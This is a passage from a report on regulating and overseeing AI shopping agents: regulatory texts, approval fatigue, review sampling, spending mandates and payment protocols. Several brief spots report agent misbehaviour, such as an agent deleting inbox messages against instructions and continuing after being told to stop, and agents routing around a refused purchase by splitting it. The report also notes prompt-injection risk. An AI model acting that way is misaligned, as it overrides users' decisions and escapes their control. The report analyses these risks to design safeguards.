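Both publications are based on binding rules and add no new ones. The FCA's Consumer Duty, for example, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. The FCA can fine firms, ban individuals from regulated work and prosecute. Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, so it cannot avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider.

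These expectations come from a sector in which people still make most of the decisions. In a survey that the FCA and the Bank of England published on 26 October, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the firms used these agents mostly to support decisions that humans made and carried out. Oversight is largely built into that kind of work, but a firm whose agent makes the payment itself has to create it separately.

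### The joint statement on personal agents

The CMA, the FCA, the data protection regulator (the ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In March 2026 the forum published a foresight paper on agentic AI, describing it as a contribution to debate, not policy. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* lists among its themes that human involvement must be real when a decision has legal or other significant consequences, and that businesses should set clear thresholds at which an agent defers to a person.

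The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement dated 30 October, explains how existing law applies to personal agents and what each regulator is doing about them. The regulators welcome such agents but warn of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) sets out what they want businesses to think about:

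- how consumers will know that an agent is acting for them, and how they give it permission
- how the business will disclose commercial interests that influence the agent's recommendations
- who is responsible if something goes wrong, and how consumers can put it right

These points concern permission and accountability. A deployer could settle all of them without any employee ever looking at a purchase.

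Consumers seem to want to approve purchases before an AI agent makes them. The DRCF's later report on consumers and AI, which Lewis Silkin also summarises, cites a survey in which 66% of people trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. People also worried far more about an unauthorised payment they could not undo than about a bad café recommendation. This supports the CMA's idea of asking for confirmation when the risk is high.

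In a joint letter to ministers on 16 November, the four regulators said they expect firms to identify and meet the legal requirements before launching an agent, and to assess later changes to the product against those requirements (DRCF, 2026). Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) notes that an update that reduces human oversight can change the legal analysis even if the product's purpose stays the same. For instance, if Meta let Muse make purchases without asking users, it would have to reconsider what they had agreed to and how clearly it had explained the change.

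Regulators are doing some of the monitoring of Muse themselves. Meta changed its terms after talks with the CMA, whose chief executive told LBC that it now needed to examine how Muse works in practice (*Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*). Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which will let the regulator follow the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Regulators can review the product this way, but they will not review individual orders such as Ana's.

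### Oversight in data protection law

The ICO's own expectations concern personal data. Malcolm (2026) writes for the regulator in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that organisations must be able to show continuously how they comply with data protection law, and that people need meaningful control over how agents use their information. The ICO had warned in October that an agent's autonomy is no excuse for poor compliance, and it plans to publish detailed guidance in spring 2027. An agent that handled Ana's name and address properly could meet these expectations even if it bought the wrong ink.

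Data protection law also has an older, binding rule on human involvement. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions, people can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. The UK relaxed its version in 2025 but kept the right to human intervention. Under the UK version, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

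These rules would cover a lender's automated refusal to give Ana credit at the checkout, but almost certainly not her purchase of dishwasher tablets, even though that purchase creates a contract. Even where the rules apply, they do not require anybody to monitor the agent, because the human usually steps in after a single decision, at the customer's request.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, issued guidance on agentic AI in February 2026. The AEPD holds organisations responsible for the personal data their agents process, however autonomous the agents are, and advises them to decide at the design stage where a person should intervene. In its case study, the CMA similarly expects the business to choose in advance which actions need a human.

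### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act describes oversight in more detail than any of the British texts, and it is binding law. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
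- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

A separate provision, Article 26, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly requires live supervision, meaning that people can watch the system and stop it. It does not generally require anyone to approve each output. It makes an explicit exception for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

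Ana's agent would almost certainly fall outside Article 14, because household shopping is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. It also includes checking people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. An agent that decided whether Ana could have a loan would be high-risk, but one that chose a home insurance policy for her probably would not, because it would be choosing a product rather than assessing her as a customer.

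The Act originally gave companies until 2 August 2026 to prepare for the duties on the listed uses. In May, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Buza and Giardini, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). The agreement moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

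### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It is voluntary, but more specific about approval than the British guidance. Under the framework, organisations should set checkpoints at which the agent has to wait for a person's approval, for example before high-stakes actions or irreversible ones such as payments, or when it behaves unusually. The framework also suggests letting users set their own boundaries, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount, as Ana has done with her £40 threshold. After deployment, organisations should monitor their agents and check whether the human oversight is still working.

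United States federal law has no general requirement for human oversight of shopping agents. The ban on unfair or deceptive business practices applies to companies that deploy these agents, but it concerns how they treat customers, not how they supervise software. Financial firms face more specific demands. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues write in *Does Your AI Need a Boss?* that federal banking agencies and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, increasingly expect firms to deal with unauthorised actions and inadequate supervision. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests that firms using agents consider where they need a human in the loop.

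Chandrasekhar and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, propose managing agents much as companies manage employees. A company should separate what an agent can technically do from what it has authority to do, require approval for some actions, and log and monitor the rest. It should also periodically test whether an agent with significant authority keeps to its restrictions when someone tries to persuade it to break them. The CMA makes the same comparison when it holds businesses responsible for their agents as they are for their staff. The comparison fits the milder reading of "human in the loop", since few employers approve every action of an experienced employee. But an agent that misreads cartridge numbers could spoil thousands of orders before the next weekly review, while an employee with the same fault would spoil a few a day. An agent's work therefore has to be reviewed more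 often than a person's would be in the same job.

### A definition that fits most of the texts

| Text | Whom it concerns | Oversight it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA guidance, March 2026 | Businesses using agents with customers | Review; approval if read literally | Guidance on binding consumer law |
| *Agentic AI and consumers*, case study | A business supplying a shopping agent | Approval of high-risk actions, review, accountability | Illustration |
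| FCA good and poor practice, October 2026 | Financial firms | Review, escalation, accountability | Examples; the rules behind them bind |
| FCA agentic AI expectations, November 2026 | Financial firms; technology companies entering finance | Accountability; real-time controls, human or automatic | Expectations; the rules behind them bind |
| DRCF joint statement, October 2026 | Businesses offering or dealing with personal agents | Clear permission, accountability | Explanation of existing law |
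| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations making significant automated decisions about people | Human intervention in individual decisions | Binding |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Live supervision, with power to override and stop | Binding, but not for ordinary shopping agents |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations deploying agents | Approval at checkpoints, monitoring, accountability | Voluntary |

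In the sense most of these texts share, continuous human oversight of a purchasing agent means that, for as long as the agent is in use, identified people at the deployer have the ability, competence and authority to monitor, stop and correct it, and a duty to check its purchases regularly.

For Ana's agent, this means that someone at the deployer can open the log of its tool calls, can suspend it the same day, and examines a sample of orders and complaints at set intervals. The definition does not require anyone to watch each search or approve purchases, although the CMA's case study and Singapore's framework add approval for risky actions. A deployer that only gives Ana an approval button does not meet the definition, because she has no duty to check anything and cannot see that the agent has bought the same wrong cartridge for 300 other customers.

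The CMA's guidance fits the definition if "a human in the loop" means what the guidance's examples describe, but is stricter than the definition if the phrase has its usual meaning. The FCA's October examples and Singapore's framework fit. Article 14's content fits, especially alongside the deployer's duties in Article 26, but Article 14 does not apply to ordinary shopping agents.

The DRCF statement calls for less, because a business can make permission and responsibility clear without checking any purchases. The FCA's November expectations only partly match the idea of continuous human oversight, since automatic controls could satisfy the demand to manage risks in real time. Article 22 of the GDPR covers single decisions, and the ICO's current expectations cover personal data. General consumer law in the United States does not require such oversight either. It can penalise a deployer for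 misleading its customers, but a deployer does not break federal law merely by never looking at purchases.

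## How many purchases a person can supervise

Taken literally, the CMA's phrase "a human in the loop" would require a person to check every purchase before it goes through. In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that relying on a human in the loop for everything autonomous agents do was "unlikely to be realistic". She also said that the existing frameworks were not built with such agents in mind.

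Seers, reporting for Reuters, saw a potential shift in the Bank of England's approach, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. Some of the firms it supervises already doubted that they were. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes meetings in late 2025 at which several participants wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！*, Hong Kong's securities regulator said in November that controls should match an application's authority and potential impact, and that it would not require human approval of every output or action.

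The only reason Breeden gives is that she expects the financial system to operate more autonomously, "at scale and speed". A full argument would need three premises: that agents act too often and too fast for people to keep up, that people pay less attention the more often an agent asks for approval, and that having to approve everything removes the benefit of delegating.

### Volume and speed

Whether agents act too often for a person to supervise depends on what counts as an action and who is checking. If Ana's agent makes five purchases a month, she can easily approve all five. But each purchase may involve dozens of searches and page views, and approving those would take her longer than doing the shopping herself. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) studies how often agents should ask for confirmation during long tasks. One participant would rather do the job themselves than check every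 step.

The deployer's staff have a harder task. If its agents make 10,000 purchases a day and comparing each order with the user's request takes two minutes, checking them all would take 333 hours, or a day's work for 50 people. At £15 an hour, each check would cost 50p, which is tolerable for a £400 television but too much for a £2 sponge. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer service agent. The share may be lower in shopping, because checking an order probably takes less time than checking a conversation with a bank customer.

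Speed is less of an obstacle to approval, because software can hold a checkout until somebody answers. A delay of seconds can matter in financial trading, which Breeden was also discussing, but an order for dishwasher tablets can usually wait until the evening. Speed is a bigger problem for someone who has to watch the agent and step in. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly.

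### What approval rates show

People can approve mistakes because of approval fatigue or automation bias, which are easy to confuse. Approval fatigue means they stop reading requests closely because there are so many. Automation bias means they trust a computer's output more than the evidence justifies, which can happen on the first request. Asking less often should reduce fatigue, but not necessarily automation bias.

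Most of the data on approvals comes from coding. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests, and over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because if 1% of purchases are wrong, a perfect reviewer still approves 99% of them, close to the 100% approved by a user who never looks. To tell careful users from careless ones, a deployer would need to know which purchases were wrong and whether users refused them.

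*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. The way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files. Some reports fall into both groups. People rarely report an approval that went well, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often approval works.

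*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver work, not growing trust. This is a problem for agents that learn from past answers. If Ana approves ten orders without reading them, the software may stop asking her.

### How habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with its models. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops). Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by stepping in when needed instead of approving each action.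 That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether they catch as many mistakes as they did when approving each action.

Interrupting an agent may work less well in shopping than in programming. A programmer is often at the screen while the agent works, and can usually restore an earlier version of the code. Ana uses an agent so that she can do something else, and it may finish the order before she looks. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic measured across its other customers, and e-commerce for a few percent at most. If shoppers also relax after a run of good orders, they may stop approving purchases and not watch the agent either.

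### Supervisors who are not programmers

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment closer to household shopping. In it, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, which included spending money, sending messages and deleting things. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to allow each action. For the second group, an AI model reviewed each action. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, then decided only when an "ask" rule applied.

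The people who set rules received fewer requests, 10.9 on average instead of 18, yet the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. If fatigue were the only problem, fewer requests should have led to better decisions.

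The 140 rules came from 35 people, who together faced 245 excessive actions and let through 60% of them. The 20-point gap between the groups implies that people who decided on every action still let through about 40%. Some participants may have liked the extras, as Ana might like the blender in case A, so not every approval was necessarily careless. Participants also weren't spending their own money, and one simulated day can't show how attention changes over months.

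Two other studies suggest how automation bias might affect shoppers. When participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) mistook a wrong answer for a right one, they often justified this by saying the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. In case B, Ana might likewise approve the wrong ink because the app shows that the agent opened a page about compatibility. A redesigned display helped the study's 12 participants find errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the group was so small.

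The supervisors in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* did better. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulative designs when they were supervising an agent, often because they ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. In a shop, this would stop some good orders too. They also concentrated on the path the agent chose and noticed less of the rest of the page. In case D, Ana might study the £38 water filter carefully and never look for the shop that sells it for £32.

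### When asking is worth the trouble

A person who approves every purchase still benefits from delegation unless checking takes nearly as long as shopping. Ana can approve her usual dishwasher tablets in seconds. To check the ink, she has to find her printer on the compatibility list, which is much of the work she wanted to avoid.

As a rough test, a request is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the purchase is wrong, d is the chance that Ana notices, L is what she would lose, and c is the cost of her time. Suppose that p is 1%, d is 80%, and each check takes a minute that she values at 20p. For the £35 cartridge, the left side is 28p, so asking is just worthwhile. For £6 bin bags it is about 5p, so the agent should buy them without asking. If the bags come from a seller whose orders go wrong 10% of the time, the figure rises to 48p and the agent should ask.

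The result also depends on Ana's attention. If habit reduces her chance of noticing from 80% to 50%, asking her about the cartridge is worth only 17.5p, which no longer justifies the minute it takes.

*When Should Users Check?* uses a fuller model that times checks according to the agent's accuracy and how long it takes to confirm, diagnose, correct and redo the work. Participants were content with fewer checks when the agent was accurate. They also wanted some checks before the end of a task. In case E, the agent would therefore ask Ana which size of bin bag she wants before comparing shops, rather than after filling the basket.

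### What financial firms do now

Financial firms in the UK have mostly avoided the problem so far by keeping decisions with people. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its October survey with the FCA, had 196 respondents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) breaks down the use of agents at the 105 that answered in full, some of which used them in several ways:

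| Use of agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting human decisions | 80% |
| Carrying out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acting with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |

No more than 9% of survey respondents used agents for sensitive activities such as initiating payments, or planned to within a year. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) attributes this to reluctance to let agents make high-impact decisions.

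DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms surveyed had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. For their most important systems from outside suppliers, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. The survey covers only the firms that took part, and their most common agents were for office productivity and coding, so it provides little evidence about shops.

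### What a sample can find

A deployer that can't check every purchase can check a sample. Suppose that 1% of its 10,000 daily purchases are wrong, and that a reviewer examines a random 2% and spots 80% of the errors she sees. The number she finds each day is, on average,

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6

She examines 200 orders, two of them wrong, and at a detection rate of 80% finds 1.6 of the day's 100 errors. The other 98.4 go unnoticed unless customers complain. Checking every order would find 80 errors, but only with 50 times the staff, all staying as alert as she is even though 99 of every 100 orders are fine. The 80% rate may itself be optimistic, since an order for counterfeit toothbrush heads, as in case C, looks normal in the log.

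Sampling is better at finding a recurring fault than an error that happens only once, which has a 1.6% chance of being found. Suppose a misread compatibility list causes 30 of the 100 daily errors, each sending a customer the same wrong cartridge. The reviewer has a 38% chance of catching at least one of these on the first day and a 91% chance within five days. Once she catches one, she can search the log for every order of that cartridge. But after five days, 150 customers have paid for ink that doesn't fit.

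The reviewer can find more errors by looking where they are common. If 1,000 of the orders come from unfamiliar sellers and 5% of those are wrong, checking 200 of them would find eight errors a day instead of 1.6. She would still need some random checks, because targeted ones could miss errors like case B, which involves a genuine shop and an ordinary price.

### Asking rarely and showing the right facts

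People who defend human approval can accept these calculations, because they need not require approval for every purchase. In his letter to The Business Times, Pan proposes that oversight should depend on the risk, judged by the value at stake, the effect on the customer, uncertainty, and whether the action is reversible. He says a large transfer to a new counterparty, for example, may need human judgement. For shopping, this suggests that an agent should ask for approval when the price is above a certain amount or the seller is unfamiliar.

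Suppose that Ana's agent follows both rules, and that only the seller of the water filter is new to her.

| Case | Would the agent ask? | What Ana would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| A: £60 blender | Yes, because of the price | The item and its price |
| B: £35 wrong ink | No | Her printer's model beside the seller's compatibility list |
| C: £22 counterfeit toothbrush heads | No | Nothing on the page would reveal the fakes |
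| D: £38 water filter | Yes, because of the seller | The price at other shops |
| E: £6 bin bags | No | The two sizes she has bought before |

These rules would give Ana a chance to stop two of the five purchases. Lowering the price threshold to £30 would include the ink as well, but a request showing only "£35, printer ink" would not help her. The software could also request her approval for any product that has to fit something she already owns, if an automated check can recognise such purchases.

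*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users the important actions, any unexpected behaviour and whether they can undo the result. For the ink, that means the total price, the return terms and the evidence that the cartridge fits. The request should show the seller's own list, because if the agent only writes "compatible with your printer", it repeats its mistake in a form Ana is likely to believe. If the agent could not find a list, it should tell her.

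Refusals need as much care as approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents, by design, look for another route after a user denies permission. If Ana refuses a £46 bulk pack, her agent might buy two £23 packs that need no approval. The software should therefore apply her refusal to any purchase for the same purpose, not just that order, until she says otherwise.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer at the deployer needs enough time to check each order. Reviewing 200 orders at two minutes each takes six hours and 40 minutes. If a manager raises the target to 400, the reviewer has half as long for each order and will probably skip the compatibility list first. The deployer can measure the effect by adding orders it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewer finds.

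The reviewer also needs the user's original words, the product page as it appeared when the agent made the purchase, and other offers from that day. A reviewer who has a receipt for a £35 cartridge but doesn't know which printer Ana owns can't tell whether the cartridge fits.

A reviewer needs a way to stop the agent that works outside the model, because the agent may ignore an instruction to stop. The reviewer also needs permission to use it without first finding a manager. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

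Finally, stopping the agent must not count against the reviewer. If she wrongly halts all ink orders because of two suspicious cartridges, the deployer loses an afternoon's sales and everyone knows she caused it. If she lets the orders through and the fault is real, customers bear the cost over several weeks, and perhaps nobody will trace it to her. Judging her by the number of orders she clears gives her a reason to keep approving.

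## Delegated authority and spending limits

When Ana does not approve a purchase herself, her agent needs authority she gave it earlier. A mandate records that authority, and payment systems can enforce some of its terms without human supervision.

### The parts of a mandate

A complete mandate settles who grants the authority, which agent receives it, what the agent may buy and from whom, how much it may spend on one purchase and in total, when the authority ends, and how the user can withdraw it sooner. Ana's instruction (£100 a month on household goods, with her approval above £40) covers only part of this. In full, her mandate might read:

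| Part | Ana's terms |
|---|---|
| User | Ana, who holds the card |
| Agent | The shopping agent in her account with one named deployer, which may not pass the authority to another agent |
| Goods | Household goods for her own home; no alcohol, subscriptions or credit agreements |
| Sellers | Any shop that delivers to her address |
| Limit per purchase | £40 including delivery; above that, the agent must ask her first |
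| Total limit | £100 per calendar month, including purchases she approves |
| Payment method | One debit card |
| Duration | 12 months from the day she signs |
| Withdrawal | At any time, in the agent's app or through her bank, for every order the agent has not yet placed |

Small details change the result. If the £40 limit excluded delivery, the agent could buy a £38 item with £4 postage without asking. Some terms stay vague however carefully Ana writes them. A blender is arguably a household good, so in case A the price limit clearly rules out the purchase but the category does not.

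### From consent to delegation

Payment rules generally assume that the customer is present. She starts the payment, her bank checks who she is, and the money moves. Open banking, which lets customers give other firms access to their bank accounts, already allows revocable consent with a set scope and end date. But a person still has to click "approve", which doesn't suit an agent that may act days or weeks later. Mills concludes that a firm now needs more than the customer's consent and must also be able to show that the agent's action falls within a "valid, live and properly scoped delegation of authority".

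Ana's delegation is valid if she granted it to this agent. It is live if it has not expired and she has not withdrawn it. If she cancels on Monday and the agent orders tablets on Tuesday, the agent has no authority to do so, even though she once consented to such purchases. The agent exceeds the delegation's scope when it buys the £60 blender.

Ana's bank would have to check all this in real time, without asking her to prove her identity again. Mills finds that the UK has no standard framework for these checks. The country does not define an agent's identity or keep a register of the companies that operate agents, so a bank cannot tell Ana's agent from an impersonator. Card networks and technology companies are building their own systems, which don't work with one another.

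A single instruction can also set off several legal steps, which the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) calls the "bundling" of actions. A shopping agent might collect personal data, recommend a product, accept the seller's terms, start the payment and share data with other companies, and the user might not experience any of these as a separate decision. The paper questions whether consumers will understand what they have asked the agent to do and when it will check back with them.

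Suppose Ana's agent finds ink for £5 and accepts terms that renew the order at £25 a month. The first payment is far below her limit, but the agent has signed her up to a continuing contract. Her full mandate rules out subscriptions for this reason. A spending limit does not control which terms the agent may accept or who may receive her address. The DRCF suggests that an agent might have to ask permission when it needs payment details, with separate permissions for the data it can use.

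### Strong customer authentication

UK payment rules require strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. As Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* explains, the payer must provide at least two independent elements from knowledge (such as a PIN), possession (such as a phone) and inherence (such as a fingerprint). The payer must also be made aware of the amount and the payee.

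Ana's agent has no fingerprint, but it could hold her password and a key from her phone. These might look like two elements, but they would prove only that someone had given both to the software. Another problem is that when Ana signs a 12-month mandate, nobody knows the amount or payee of each future payment, such as £18 to a particular shop in March. ChatGPT Wallet avoids the difficulty by having the user authorise each payment, but this interrupts her every time.

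As a possible workaround, Ana could authenticate once, when she sets up the agent, and authorise it to act from then on. Her wallet could turn that authentication into a token that the agent uses for later payments. She could also add certain shops to her bank's list of trusted beneficiaries. Under an existing exemption, later payments to those shops need no further authentication.

The trusted list approves shops rather than individual purchases, so the agent could buy anything a trusted supermarket sells. If Ana authenticates only at set-up, she won't know the later amounts, although with a cap she would at least know the maximum. Solicitors Journal says such arrangements will have to meet the requirements in substance as well as form, and it does not treat any of them as certain to comply.

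According to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026), the UK government has confirmed that it will revoke the authentication requirements in the Payment Services Regulations 2017 so that the FCA can set rules that focus more on outcomes. The Treasury is still considering how the law on consent and liability should treat agents.

An outcomes-based rule could let a bank accept a signed mandate as proof of Ana's authority, but it could also leave the bank unsure how much proof is enough. Mills expects a firm that cannot tell who would bear a loss to ask the customer to confirm each step, whatever she authorised beforehand.

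### A signed mandate in use

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for proving what a user has authorised. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, now at version 0.2, assumes that developers cannot prevent prompt injection and treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, therefore has to do the checking.

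AP2 divides the agent's authority into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the shop checks it. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and by what method, and the companies that handle the money check it. UCP, a shopping standard that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. Either mandate is "open" while it contains only conditions and "closed" once it applies to a specific order.

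Here is how Ana's agent would buy the £18 dishwasher tablets while she is away:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates, with conditions such as a maximum price of £40.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code shows Ana the conditions. She approves them, for example with her fingerprint, and the software adds a digital signature. Anyone who later alters the text will break the signature.
3. The agent finds the tablets, and the shop sends it a signed checkout with the item and the price.
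4. The agent's software closes both mandates by signing them with its own key, which the open mandates specify. It includes a code computed from the shop's checkout, so that nobody can use the closed mandates for a different basket.
5. Ana's wallet checks the £18 payment against her conditions and issues a payment token. The card network may check the payment too.
6. The shop checks the basket against the checkout mandate and takes the payment, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order.
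7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

For the £46 bulk pack, the agent would use AP2's other mode, in which Ana sees the finished order and signs it herself. A shop that is unsure whether an order meets her conditions can also ask her to come back and confirm it.

The split also helps keep Ana's price limit from the shop. The limit is in the payment mandate, which the shop does not normally need to see unless it processes its own payments. If the shop knew her agent could pay up to £40, it would have little reason to charge £32.

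The signature proves that Ana approved the conditions on the screen, but not that she read them or that the agent's draft matched what she meant. It also ties the mandate to a key rather than a model, so the mandate can remain valid if the deployer replaces the model the next day, even though the new model may choose different products.

### Where Ana's terms don't fit

AP2 has built-in conditions for sellers, items, price, total budget, payment method, dates and how often the agent may pay. The £40 limit is easy to express, but the £100 monthly limit is harder because the budget condition counts all spending under the mandate and does not reset each month. Setting the payment frequency to "monthly" would not help, since the agent could then make only one payment a month. Ana would need a new £100 mandate every month.

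The budget rule has no step for refunds either. If she sends back £35 of ink, the agent still has only £65 left.

No existing condition is equivalent to "household goods". The items condition lists acceptable products by their identifiers, so Ana could authorise three particular packs of tablets, but not a category. The list also applies to only one checkout, so it cannot cover a year of separate orders. She could leave out the items and restrict the shops instead, but then her agent could buy wine from the supermarket. Developers may define new conditions, such as one for product categories, but these work only at shops whose software recognises them, because other shops must reject any mandate that contains them.

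AP2 is currently better suited to a single errand, such as buying a specific pair of shoes for under $100, than to Ana's standing permission.

AP2 may also change, because Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop common specifications for agents' purchases, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 standardises how consent and delegation are defined, while Verifiable Intent standardises how to represent and verify that consent as evidence. They will help Ana only at shops that support at least one of them.

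### Payment tokens

A payment token carries less detail than a signed mandate, but it can work with cards that shops already accept. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* quotes Viraj Gupta, who runs Stripe's card and token products, on the tokens that Visa and Mastercard provide for agents. Once a customer lets an agent shop, Stripe obtains a token from one of the networks and passes it on. Gupta describes the token as "scoped to the customer's intent". It works at many sellers, and the network verifies and authorises each payment.

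A token can enforce Ana's intent only where the network has the data to check it. The network can compare an amount with a limit. To check whether a cartridge fits her printer, it would also need someone to send it the cartridge number and the printer model, and a normal card payment includes neither.

OpenAI and Stripe developed another system, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, for orders between agents and businesses. It can use shared payment tokens, which Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* defines as limited references to a stored payment method that never reveal the card number. Each token specifies a seller, a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The sample token in Stripe's documentation page *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* lets a seller charge up to $10 and expires after 24 hours.

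These limits protect Ana from a shop that tries to charge more than the agreed price, and from a thief who tries to use the token elsewhere. They give her less protection from her own agent. According to Stripe, the agent issues the token with a request that specifies the seller and the amount. If the agent has chosen a £60 blender, it can request a £60 token. Ana's £40 limit holds only if software that the model cannot override blocks larger requests, or if her card has its own limit.

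### Budgets for a session

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a payment service that can limit how much an agent spends in a session. AWS's *Create a payment session* says a session has an end time and an optional budget. Once the session expires or the agent reaches the budget, the service denies further payment requests. AWS's *SessionLimits* contains only one setting, the maximum total spend, so the budget alone would not stop an agent from spending it all on one item.

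TechInformed reports that the developer sets the budget before the agent runs and AWS enforces it in its own infrastructure. Ana would therefore rely on the deployer to copy her limit correctly. The preview version is also meant for a different kind of shopping: paying for online resources in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar.

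Budgets are less reliable when an agent has several ways to pay. If Ana's agent can use a card token and a separate wallet, each with a £100 limit, it can spend £200 without exceeding either limit. To enforce a limit on her total spending, one party has to count every payment. Her bank can do this if all the payments come from one account, and the deployer can if all the orders go through its software. Mills points out that complex mandates covering several merchants are currently either impossible or rely on workarounds that lack legal standing.

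### Withdrawing the authority

Ana's withdrawal works only if it takes effect everywhere the agent can spend. Mills warns that the way to revoke an agent's authority differs between platforms. AP2 recommends that the agent's app let users manage their active mandates, but leaves the details to the app. The checks it lists for shops and wallets cover the signatures, the terms and the conditions, but include no separate step to find out whether the user has changed her mind.

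When Ana cancels in the app, the software will stop signing orders if it is working properly. But an attacker who controls the software may still be able to use her mandate until the mandate expires.

A short expiry time limits this danger. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and the mandates in its examples last one hour. That is long enough to buy shoes, but Ana would have to sign again before almost every household order and might as well approve each purchase. Monthly mandates would be a reasonable compromise. She would sign 12 times a year, and someone who took over the agent could spend at most £100 before the mandate expired, compared with £1,200 under a single yearly mandate.

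Cancelling a mandate in one company's app does not necessarily cancel a token that the agent has already sent to a shop, so tokens need to be handled separately. Forkast reports that consumers can revoke access at any time, and Stripe's token record includes the time and reason of any deactivation. When Ana withdraws her permission, the deployer should block new orders, deactivate every unused token and tell her which orders have already gone through.

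Ana should also be able to ask her bank to block the agent's payments, in case the deployer is slow or its app is not working. Blocking the agent's token would be better than blocking her whole card, which would stop her other payments too.

### The blender and the ink

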